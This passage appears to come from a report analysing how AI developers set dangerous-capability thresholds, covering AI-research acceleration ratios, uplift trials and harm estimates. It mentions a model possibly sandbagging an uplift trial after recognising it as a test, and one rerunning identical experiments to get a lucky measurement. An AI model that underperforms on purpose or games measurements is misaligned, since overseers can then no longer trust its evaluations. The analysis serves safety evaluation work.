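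The July change matters if progress from other sources slows down. Suppose progress without AI help would have fallen from 16 points a year to 8, and AI help brings it back to 16. On a literal reading, the April wording would count this as a crossing, because AI has doubled the rate of progress. The July wording wouldn't, because 16 is no faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that progress in such a case might well continue at the same pace rather than accelerate, and that the company wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It adds that this has been hard to define.

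### From scores to a ratio

Anterola and colleagues turn the comparison into arithmetic in four steps.

1. Choose an index that covers several years and still has room at the top. They choose the ECI.
2. Fit a straight line to a company's scores over a fixed past period. The slope of this line, in points per year, is the baseline.
3. Take the company's latest model that beats all its earlier ones. Divide its gain over the previous best model by the time between the two releases. This is the new slope.
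4. Divide the new slope by the baseline. The company has crossed the threshold if the ratio is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart.

A company that releases a better model every two months could never meet the last condition. Such a company instead compares its new model with the most recent frontier model that is at least three months older. If a measure grows exponentially, as the time horizon does, the same steps apply to its logarithm.

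### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a score of about 161 on its own version of the ECI. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 152 but was only 61 days older, so Anterola and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. Their baseline is the progress from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 and came out 357 days later.

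| Slope | Calculation | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 | 16.36 | 1 |
| From Opus 4.5 | (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| From Opus 4.6 | (161 − 152) ÷ 61 × 365 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

Both ratios are between 2 and 5, so the jump passes Anthropic's twofold line but not OpenAI's fivefold one. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to reach five times the baseline. Under OpenAI's multiple, the speed-up would have been too small whatever its cause, while under Anthropic's the decision depended on whether AI had caused it.

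The ratio of 2.66 depends heavily on Opus 4.5's score. If scores had risen in a straight line from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 149, four points more than the value that Anterola and colleagues read off Anthropic's chart. Using 149 instead lowers the ratio to 2.0. When a slope is calculated from only two models, a low score for the first makes it look as if progress sped up with the second.

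Random error also affects the ratio more when less time separates the two models. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the new model is exactly on a trend of 16.36 points a year. With 61 days between the models, the slope has a standard deviation of about 17 points a year, and the ratio exceeds 2 by chance about one time in six. With 134 days between them, this happens about one time in 60. One argument for a fivefold line is that the ratio would almost never exceed 5 by chance over either gap.

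A company can also lower its ratio by announcing a model later. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 45 days later, the ratio from Opus 4.5 would have been just under 2. The model would have been just as capable, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it becomes available internally. They suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to stay below the line.

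### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

For its own calculation, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its successive frontier models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. A later break leaves fewer models in the second segment, so Mythos Preview has more influence on its slope. The choice of breakpoint alone can therefore determine whether the result falls above or below a twofold threshold.

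Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and by repeating the fit as of each past release date to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. The company names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score imprecise, and most are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

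Anterola and colleagues are more confident in the index. They cite a finding by Ho and colleagues, who devised its method, that the slope depends little on which benchmarks are included. Both views can be right, because the slope across many models can be stable even if a single model's score near the ceiling is not.

### Anthropic's case that AI did not cause the speed-up

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the rate.

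The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with those involved in the advances. It concluded that people had made them without significant help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic says this is also the evidence it can least support in public, because the research is sensitive. Outside reviewers received more detail, but other readers have to take the company's word.

Anthropic also points out that the measurement covers past progress, so any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models. Anterola and colleagues say the same of their own rule and call it conservative for that reason. However, this rules out only Mythos Preview as the cause of a measured speed-up. If AI had doubled the rate of progress, an earlier model would have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing.

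A separate question was how much Mythos Preview would speed up later research, and one outside test gave some grounds for concern. The model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to do the same, but warned that the task was unusually easy to check.

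Third, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that this doesn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to try their ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain in productivity.

The argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which economists call an elasticity. In a simple version, multiplying output by u multiplies the rate of progress by u<sup>e</sup>, where e is the elasticity. Anthropic's figures then imply an e of about 0.19. The other rows show what happens if it is higher:

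| Elasticity | Speed of progress after a fourfold productivity gain | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | About 40-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the fourfold gain that staff reported would already be enough. That figure is uncertain because it comes from an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic cautioned against expecting reliable numbers from quick answers to such a question.

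Finally, in the first weeks of internal use, staff reported that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that checking only positive claims introduces some bias, since it would miss contributions that staff had overlooked.

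Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and not on any of the four. The officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one supporting example, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

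Anterola and colleagues' rule does not depend on why progress speeds up. They argue that much faster progress would be worrying whatever caused it, because the risks of misuse would grow with it. Anthropic objects that a company would cross such a threshold whenever it hired more people or bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want to know the cause track scores on AI-research benchmarks and the amount of training computation. AI is a more likely cause if the scores rise unusually fast, and computation is a more likely cause if the amount used for training departs from its own trend.

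In April, Anthropic thought it could safely draw only one conclusion from the overall speed of progress. If progress had not accelerated at all, it reasoned, AI could not be accelerating it much. The case that prompted the July revision is an exception, because AI can offset a slowdown elsewhere and leave the overall speed unchanged. Anthropic decided that such a case would not count as crossing the threshold. This makes the threshold easier to apply, but a steady trend no longer shows that AI is contributing little.

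### Staff surveys and METR's review

Anthropic also asks its staff whether a model could replace a colleague. Of the 18 people who answered for Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had for the previous model, but it held no such discussion this time. Even if the 18 were a random sample, one yes would be compatible with anywhere from under 1% to 27% of all staff holding that view.

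When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, it concluded that an earlier survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

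METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. None of the 18 people surveyed answered yes, so excluding the missing answer would only raise the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes from 15% to 16%. METR still called the error a significant issue, and it is an awkward mistake in a company's published case for its own safety.

The objection to the overall argument is more serious. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI can do all of the research. The twofold and fivefold thresholds are meant to catch such a speed-up, and a survey about replacing colleagues could easily miss it.

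METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer that has to decide before release can't use the lack of public reports as evidence.

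In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Anterola and colleagues want the baseline period to stay fixed, because a baseline that moves with the data can hide steady acceleration. Suppose progress starts at 16 points a year and accelerates by 40% every year. One analyst compares the current speed with the speed in year 0, and another compares it with the average of the two previous years.

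| Year | Points per year | Ratio to year 0 | Ratio to the previous two years' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 22.4 | 1.40 | – |
| 2 | 31.4 | 1.96 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 43.9 | 2.74 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 61.5 | 3.84 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 5.38 | 1.63 |

The analyst with the fixed baseline sees progress cross the twofold line in year 3 and the fivefold line in year 5. The analyst with the rolling average never sees it cross either line, although progress has become more than five times as fast. The speed would have to rise by about 62% every year to reach a ratio of 2 against the rolling average, and more than triple every year to reach 5.

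A fixed baseline still requires someone to choose the period. Anthropic's February wording pointed to 2018–2024, while OpenAI's points to 2024. If progress sped up during those years, the longer period gives a lower baseline and makes the threshold easier to cross. For example, if the baseline were 10 points a year instead of 16.36, the ratio for Mythos Preview would be 4.4 rather than 2.66. The baseline may also need recalculating when new benchmarks enter the index or when better tools raise older models' scores. If human researchers with more computing power keep speeding up progress, a threshold that counts progress from any cause will eventually be exceeded permanently.

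Anthropic's July wording has elements of both kinds. The fastest rate of progress that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without significant AI help can never fall, and it can rise only while Anthropic judges that AI isn't helping much. If Anthropic decides that people caused one speed-up, the threshold for the next can therefore rise.

If Anthropic treated Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as three generations of progress without significant AI help, the fastest extended rate would be 43.58 points a year by Anterola and colleagues' figures. The next crossing would then require 87 points a year, which is 5.3 times the original baseline and a higher multiple than even OpenAI's. Anthropic could avoid this by deciding that three models in less than five months don't count as an extended period.

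### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a trend line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the trend line, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At that slope, 5.8 points is about five months of progress, less than half of the 12 months that both the twofold and the fivefold lines can represent.

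Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that the speed-up had ended. It was released too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development. It also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation, which includes only models that advance the frontier. Under this rule, the calculation includes a model that jumps ahead but excludes the lower-scoring models that follow it.

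Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 2, an internal model in that report that Anthropic does not plan to release. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%.

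A general index can thus stay almost level while the ability that matters most for a feedback loop improves noticeably. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills. A ratio calculated from public releases would leave out Model 2, even though Anthropic's researchers can use it to build the next model.

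## Placing the line by human performance, uplift trials or estimated harm

A developer that compares a new model only with earlier ones can learn that it is better, but not whether it is good enough to be dangerous. The developer can instead compare the model with human experts, run a trial to see how much it helps people with dangerous tasks, or estimate how much harm it would add. Each method assesses the danger more directly than the one before but has less evidence behind it.

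### Scores of human experts

To set a line by human performance, a developer chooses people who have the skill that attackers lack, gives them the same questions as the model, and uses their average score as the threshold. A widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which tests practical laboratory knowledge with questions that combine images with several statements to judge. In the hardest version, test-takers get credit for a question only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virology experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic considers its threshold on this test reached when a well-elicited model matches that score.

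The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose each question has five statements and counts as right only if all five are judged correctly. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly then gets about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 88% correctly gets about 53%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as the experts while being only moderately better on each statement.

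Models passed the expert average in 2024. Anterola and colleagues list approximate scores for several of them, and Anthropic's own figures for two of its models are higher:

| Test-taker | Anterola and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 22% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 38% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 42% | 48.3% |
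| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% | – |

Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of each model, including some without safeguards, which may explain part of the difference. Models do at least as well on a related test about laboratory work with human pathogens. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%.

A line at the expert average now flags every frontier model, so it no longer distinguishes between them. That would be fine if every such model could enable an attack, but a high score doesn't establish this, because an attacker needs more than virology knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that information alone may not get someone past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. A novice also has to know what to ask, recognise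 a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. After Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether developers' biology tests measure the actual risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Expert scores are more useful for ruling danger out. If a model can't answer questions that any competent virologist can answer, it probably can't replace one. Anthropic uses most of its tests this way, and METR's early warning thresholds work similarly. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources. By Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests for that threshold could no longer rule the capability out.

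It is sometimes unclear what a human score implies, even for ruling out danger. Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on a SecureBio test about unusual biological engineering, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic doesn't know what a passing score would be. It also warns that if each model improves only slightly on the last, one could cross an important threshold unnoticed.

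A developer that uses several tests also has to decide how many a model must pass to cross the threshold. For one group of four laboratory tasks, Anthropic requires human-level performance on all four. Opus 4.5 beat the humans on three but not on reading scientific figures, so it stayed below the threshold. Requiring a pass on every task makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed. If such a model has a 90% chance of matching the humans on each task, and the results are independent, it matches them on all four only 66% of the time. Under METR's template for less advanced developers, one high score is enough to require more testing.

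Thresholds can also be based on human effort. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares company thresholds of this kind. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that can find and exploit software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to discover, and can do so for much less than the black-market price. A threshold from Magic, another AI company, includes a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find unknown flaws. These thresholds describe an advantage that an attacker would care about, but someone still has to choose the one-month or tenfold cutoff.

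Elicitation can decide the result here too. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up on one programming task as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new set of supporting tools, but less than half that with the standard set-up, which put it below the line.

### Measuring what people can do with the model

An uplift trial compares two groups of people doing the same task. Both can use the internet, but only one also gets the model. Graders score the work, and the uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average without it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers that had reported such a trial by July 2025.

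In that trial, groups of 8–10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The trial addressed Anthropic's lower threshold, which is defined as significant help to people with basic technical training. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports the ratios to the control score as 1.70 and 2.53. It had concluded from a "threat analysis" that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk, but its account of the trial doesn't show how it calculated those limits.

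If the upper line refers to these scores, no model could have reached it, because a perfect score is only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If that is the standard deviation between people, and each group had nine members, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.75 to 3.65, so the trial can't show whether the true ratio is above or below the lower line of 2.8. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule the capability out and gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards, which seems right.

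### The twofold line

Anthropic used a different trial for its higher biological threshold, asking PhD-level experts to write a full protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Opus 4.5, it registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift ratio | Control score implied by the ratio | Illustrative 95% interval for the ratio |
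|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.305 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.274 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.339 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

Anthropic published no confidence intervals for these ratios, as Anterola and colleagues point out. The intervals in the last column assume ten people per group and the same 13-point spread as in the planning trial. On those assumptions, the trials can't show that Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4.

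Opus 4.5 would have reached the line if its group had averaged 0.678 instead of 0.668. A miss this narrow is weak evidence that the model's true ratio is below 2. If a model's true ratio were exactly 2, about half of all such trials would measure it below 2. Even a model with a true ratio of 2.3 would measure below 2 about 15% of the time. A cautious developer could require the whole interval to lie below 2. With groups of this size, the measured ratio would then have to be below about 1.5. Sonnet 3.7 would meet that requirement, but neither of the later models would.

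Anthropic describes its two warning signs as highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It also cautions that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying one out. Both points are reasons to treat a crossing as an early warning, but neither explains why the ratio should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, and Anthropic doesn't derive the number in its account of the trial.

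The next result did not fit the apparent trend. People using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, lower than the 0.61 Anthropic now gave for Opus 4.5 and barely higher than the 0.50 for Opus 4. They also made 6.6 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 groups had three days, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four and the Opus 4 groups two, so time may explain some of the difference. Anterola and colleagues add that the drop could be due to chance, or that the model may have recognised the trial as a test and deliberately underperformed.

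Opus 4.5's score had also changed, from 0.668 to 0.61. If the control score stayed at 0.339, this correction would lower the ratio from 1.97 to 1.80. That drop is almost six times the amount by which Opus 4.5 had originally fallen below the line.

After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered the warning sign for this trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, and no longer mentioned a ratio. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had reached the old threshold, so the change didn't reverse a result, but later models can now make fewer critical failures before reaching the warning sign.

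### A doubled score is not a doubled danger

A simple calculation shows why failures may be a better measure than scores. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others. People with Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures, so they would produce a faultless protocol about once in 80,000 attempts. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so they would produce one about once in 800. That chance rises a hundredfold, while the average score rises by only about a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.61.

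Under the same assumptions, 0.6% of protocols would be faultless at the old line of 4.5 failures and 15% at the new line of 1.8. Real failures probably cluster in the hardest steps, so these percentages aren't forecasts. A developer could still debate whether 15% is too high, which is hard to do with a ratio of rubric scores.

The same ratio can also have different consequences in different trials. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with Opus 4.5 and those with Opus 4.6 both scored about twice as high as those without a model. Anthropic still ruled out that either model had reached its higher threshold, partly because the expert graders didn't broadly consider any one plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Its criterion for this trial required both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some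 participants.

A ratio also depends on what the control group may use. A fixed baseline, such as the resources available in 2023, keeps the threshold from loosening as everyone's tools improve. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it considers the choice of baseline unresolved. It also reports that developers agree that significant help to non-experts matters, but have not agreed on how much help is "significant".

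Even a precise ratio would apply only to the people and the task in the trial. The virology trial used experts, so it provides little evidence about novices. A later section covers a randomised trial that measures the effect on novices more directly, in a real laboratory.

### Attempts, success and harm per success

The remaining anchor starts from harm. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

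Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × average harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack, then add up the differences to get the harm that AI adds. They then adjust the total for access, since a model that anyone can download is open to more misuse than one that only vetted customers can use.

An attacker usually has to complete several stages. If the chance of success is 50% at the first stage, then 20%, 50% and 10% at the next three, the overall chance is 0.5%. Each figure must assume success at the earlier stages, because a team skilled enough to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next. A model that makes the first stage certain doubles the overall chance to 1%, while one that raises the last stage from 10% to 30% triples it to 1.5%.

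An attacker is more likely to succeed at a stage if there are several ways to get through it. If the attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. An analyst who counts only one route understates the danger.

Where records don't supply these figures, analysts ask experts. In a Delphi study, each expert gives estimates privately, sees the group's answers and reasons, and then revises. Experts usually give a range for each input as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the result. If three inputs each have a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the product's 90% interval spans a factor of about 54. Multiplying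 all the low values and all the high values would give a factor of 1,000, but the three inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), numerical risk estimates for frontier AI are often based on consulting experts rather than on historical data. Consulting experts reveals where they disagree, but it does not make their guesses correct.

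### How one uncertain input moves the cut score

Suppose a developer accepts at most $200 million a year in added harm from one type of cyberattack. Attackers make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time without AI. A model changes only their chance of success. A score of 50 or less on a test of 100 tasks adds nothing to that chance, and each point above 50 adds 0.1 percentage points. Expert estimates of the average harm per success range from $3 million to $30 million.

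| Average harm per success | Increase in success chance that reaches the limit | Cut score |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 3.3 percentage points | 83 |
| $10 million | 1 percentage point | 60 |
| $30 million | 0.33 percentage points | 53 |

The tenfold uncertainty moves the cut score by 30 points. A model that scores 70 needs safeguards if a successful attack costs $10 million but not if it costs $3 million.

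How far the line moves depends on how scores relate to danger. If the added chance doubled with every 5 points, the same uncertainty would move the line by about 17 points. Developers know even less about this relationship than about the cost of attacks. Anthropic is unsure how uplift in its tests translates to the real world and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

### Cybercrime and a limit of $1 billion

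Anterola and colleagues start their cyber estimate from a figure by Lukosiute and colleagues, who put worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, used cybersecurity spending as a third source, and compared the result with 27 earlier estimates. The figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

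Losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation came to only $16.6 billion in 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since it covers only what victims reported. A threshold based on reported losses would start from a harm figure about 30 times smaller.

For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview that anyone could use through a public interface, they estimate $67.9 billion a year in added harm. As a point of reference they use $1 billion, the damage figure in California's Senate Bill 53. The law applies it to a single incident, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison with a yearly total. Since the estimate scales with the baseline, its uncertainty carries straight through:

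| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | Added harm with public access | Access that would keep added harm at $1 billion, as a share of public access |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

The range is too wide to settle how strictly a company must vet its customers, but the estimated harm from fully public access exceeds $1 billion in every row. About 73% of the estimate comes from common attacks, such as phishing, by less skilled criminals. Even if AI-assisted defence cancelled all of that, $18.25 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion with the lowest baseline, and both are above $1 billion.

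A limit of $1 billion is only 0.2% of a $500 billion baseline, so almost any model that is useful to criminals would exceed it. Anterola and colleagues also chose the other inputs themselves, including how much AI helps each type of attacker, and present them as illustrations.

Anthropic had a different reason for not setting a cyber threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, it reserved "catastrophic" for single incidents that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No cyberattack had done that, and Anthropic was unsure whether one could. The total damage from cyberattacks in a year can be enormous without any single attack coming close to that level.

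### A provisional line for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum threshold for all companies on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, not on the dollar figures. A model triggers stronger safeguards if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The budget has to be fixed because models complete more steps when they can use more tokens.

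No model completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that this change from zero marks a real shift in ability and is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. The shift matters because of the estimated harm, but the line is based partly on what earlier models had failed to do.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky attempt won't trigger it. But with the exact method named for this, Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero after just one success, however many attempts failed. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A company would prefer to make fewer attempts, so the rule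 has to specify the number.

### Why biology has no equivalent line

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but do not reach a number. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide a frequency or success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical, so experts can refine their guesses but have no outcomes to check them against.

There is also no biological counterpart to the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole attack, that models haven't already mastered and that several organisations have validated. The VCT covers only one stage. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. A RAND study compared attack plans written with and without an earlier generation of AI models and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. The study rated each plan as a whole, so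 it can't supply the stage-by-stage figures the formula needs.

AI has helped most with information, while the main obstacles are physical materials and practical skill. While those obstacles remain, better information does little to raise the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues consider this limit temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are beginning to lower the practical barriers too.

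They do describe what a future threshold should look like. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. AI would cross the threshold if it made success more than, for example, twice as likely at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, provided that the increase came from the practical stages. The factor of two comes from Anthropic's virology trial, where it applied to rubric scores rather than to the probability of a successful attack. Anthropic never derived the number in its account of the trial, but it could now become part of a common standard.

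### Bayesian networks

The formula treats types of attack as separate, but passwords stolen in one attack can make another possible. Jackson and colleagues propose modelling such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts affect which others. For every node, the analyst gives a probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. New evidence about one node then changes the probabilities of the others. They illustrate the method with AI-assisted phishing and suggest using benchmarks and attack exercises to supply the probabilities, but they don't propose a specific threshold.

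A small invented network shows how this works. Before testing, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can run a personalised phishing campaign on its own. A model with that ability would pass a test 80% of the time, and one without it 20% of the time. A campaign deceives 4% of its targets if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't. The developer requires safeguards if the expected share of targets deceived exceeds 2%.

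The expected share is 1.9% before the test. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 63% and the expected share to 2.9%, so the developer has to act. If the developer then learns that better email filters stop half of the successful messages, the expected share falls to about 1.4%.

The starting figure of 30% matters as much as the test. If it were 5%, the same test result would raise the chance of the ability only to 17% and the expected share only to 1.5%, and the developer wouldn't need safeguards. The 30% is a base rate, and a network can't supply it. Larger networks need many more of these figures, since a node with four yes-or-no influences requires 16 probabilities. The advantage is that a critic can see and replace each one.

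### When these anchors beat earlier models

A test on which models still score below experts is a better basis for ruling out danger than a list of earlier models, because the developer doesn't have to assume that those models were safe. Once models beat the experts, as they have on the VCT, the developer learns little more about danger from a higher score. Earlier models' scores are then more useful for deciding when to test again, at least until the developer finds a harder test.

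An uplift trial is worth running when a model has passed the simpler tests and the developer must decide whether people could use the information it provides. Trials are too slow to repeat for every release, so a developer can run one carefully, publish the interval, and exempt later models that score no higher than the tested model under the same conditions. This also improves the earlier-model anchor, because the trial has measured the reference model's effect on people.

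Estimated harm is the best of these anchors for choosing who gets access to a model because, unlike a test score, it depends on how the model is released. A developer can rely on an estimate when the whole plausible range leads to the same decision, as with the $1 billion limit and public access. When the range extends to both sides of the limit, the cut score depends mostly on which input the analyst preferred. In biology, developers can at least use the estimate to decide which stage of an attack to study next, but for now they have to set the line with expert tests and uplift trials.

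## Choosing a threshold by how often it should trigger

When estimates of harm are too uncertain to set a cut score, an organisation can instead choose the cut score that produces as many alarms as it can handle. It needs only a list of scores and a limit on its workload.

Suppose a regulator expects 40 new models a year and has the staff for eight full reviews. It can handle a trigger rate of 20%, so it sets the cut score just below the eighth-highest score it expects. If 80 models arrive the following year and the staff hasn't grown, it can handle a rate of only 10%, and the cut score has to rise even though no model has become safer. Minnesota's limit on prison places, covered in the next section, similarly influenced its sentencing guidelines.

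### Reviewers, delays and lost credibility

Few people can carry out such reviews. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute over 100 technical staff. If every frontier developer asked for the most thorough audit, these organisations could not meet the demand at once. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a threshold requiring many audits may encourage auditors to churn out poor ones, and that a small company might drop a product because it can't manage even a basic audit.

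Delay costs developers money, and frequent testing can become less thorough, as Anthropic found with its three-month limit. Staff who have seen several alarms come to nothing will probably also take the next one less seriously.

It is hard to tell how far such pressures have shaped existing thresholds. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how it defined its thresholds. xAI did publish numerical limits, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits apply to how often one model misbehaves, not how many models a test flags, but they still set an acceptable frequency with little connection to harm, since the institute found no threat scenario behind them and no safeguard that depended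 on them.

### Hofstee's compromise

Examiners also have to choose a cut score that people will accept. The psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a compromise between an absolute and a relative standard. *Designing and developing an app to perform Hofstee cut-off calculations* (Masters and Al-Wardy, 2021) describes it in four steps.

1. Each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable cut scores, and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates.
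2. The organisers average each of these four limits across the judges.
3. After the exam, they plot the share of candidates who would fail at every possible cut score.
4. They draw a straight line from the lowest cut and highest failure rate to the highest cut and lowest failure rate. The pass mark is the score at which this line meets the plotted curve.

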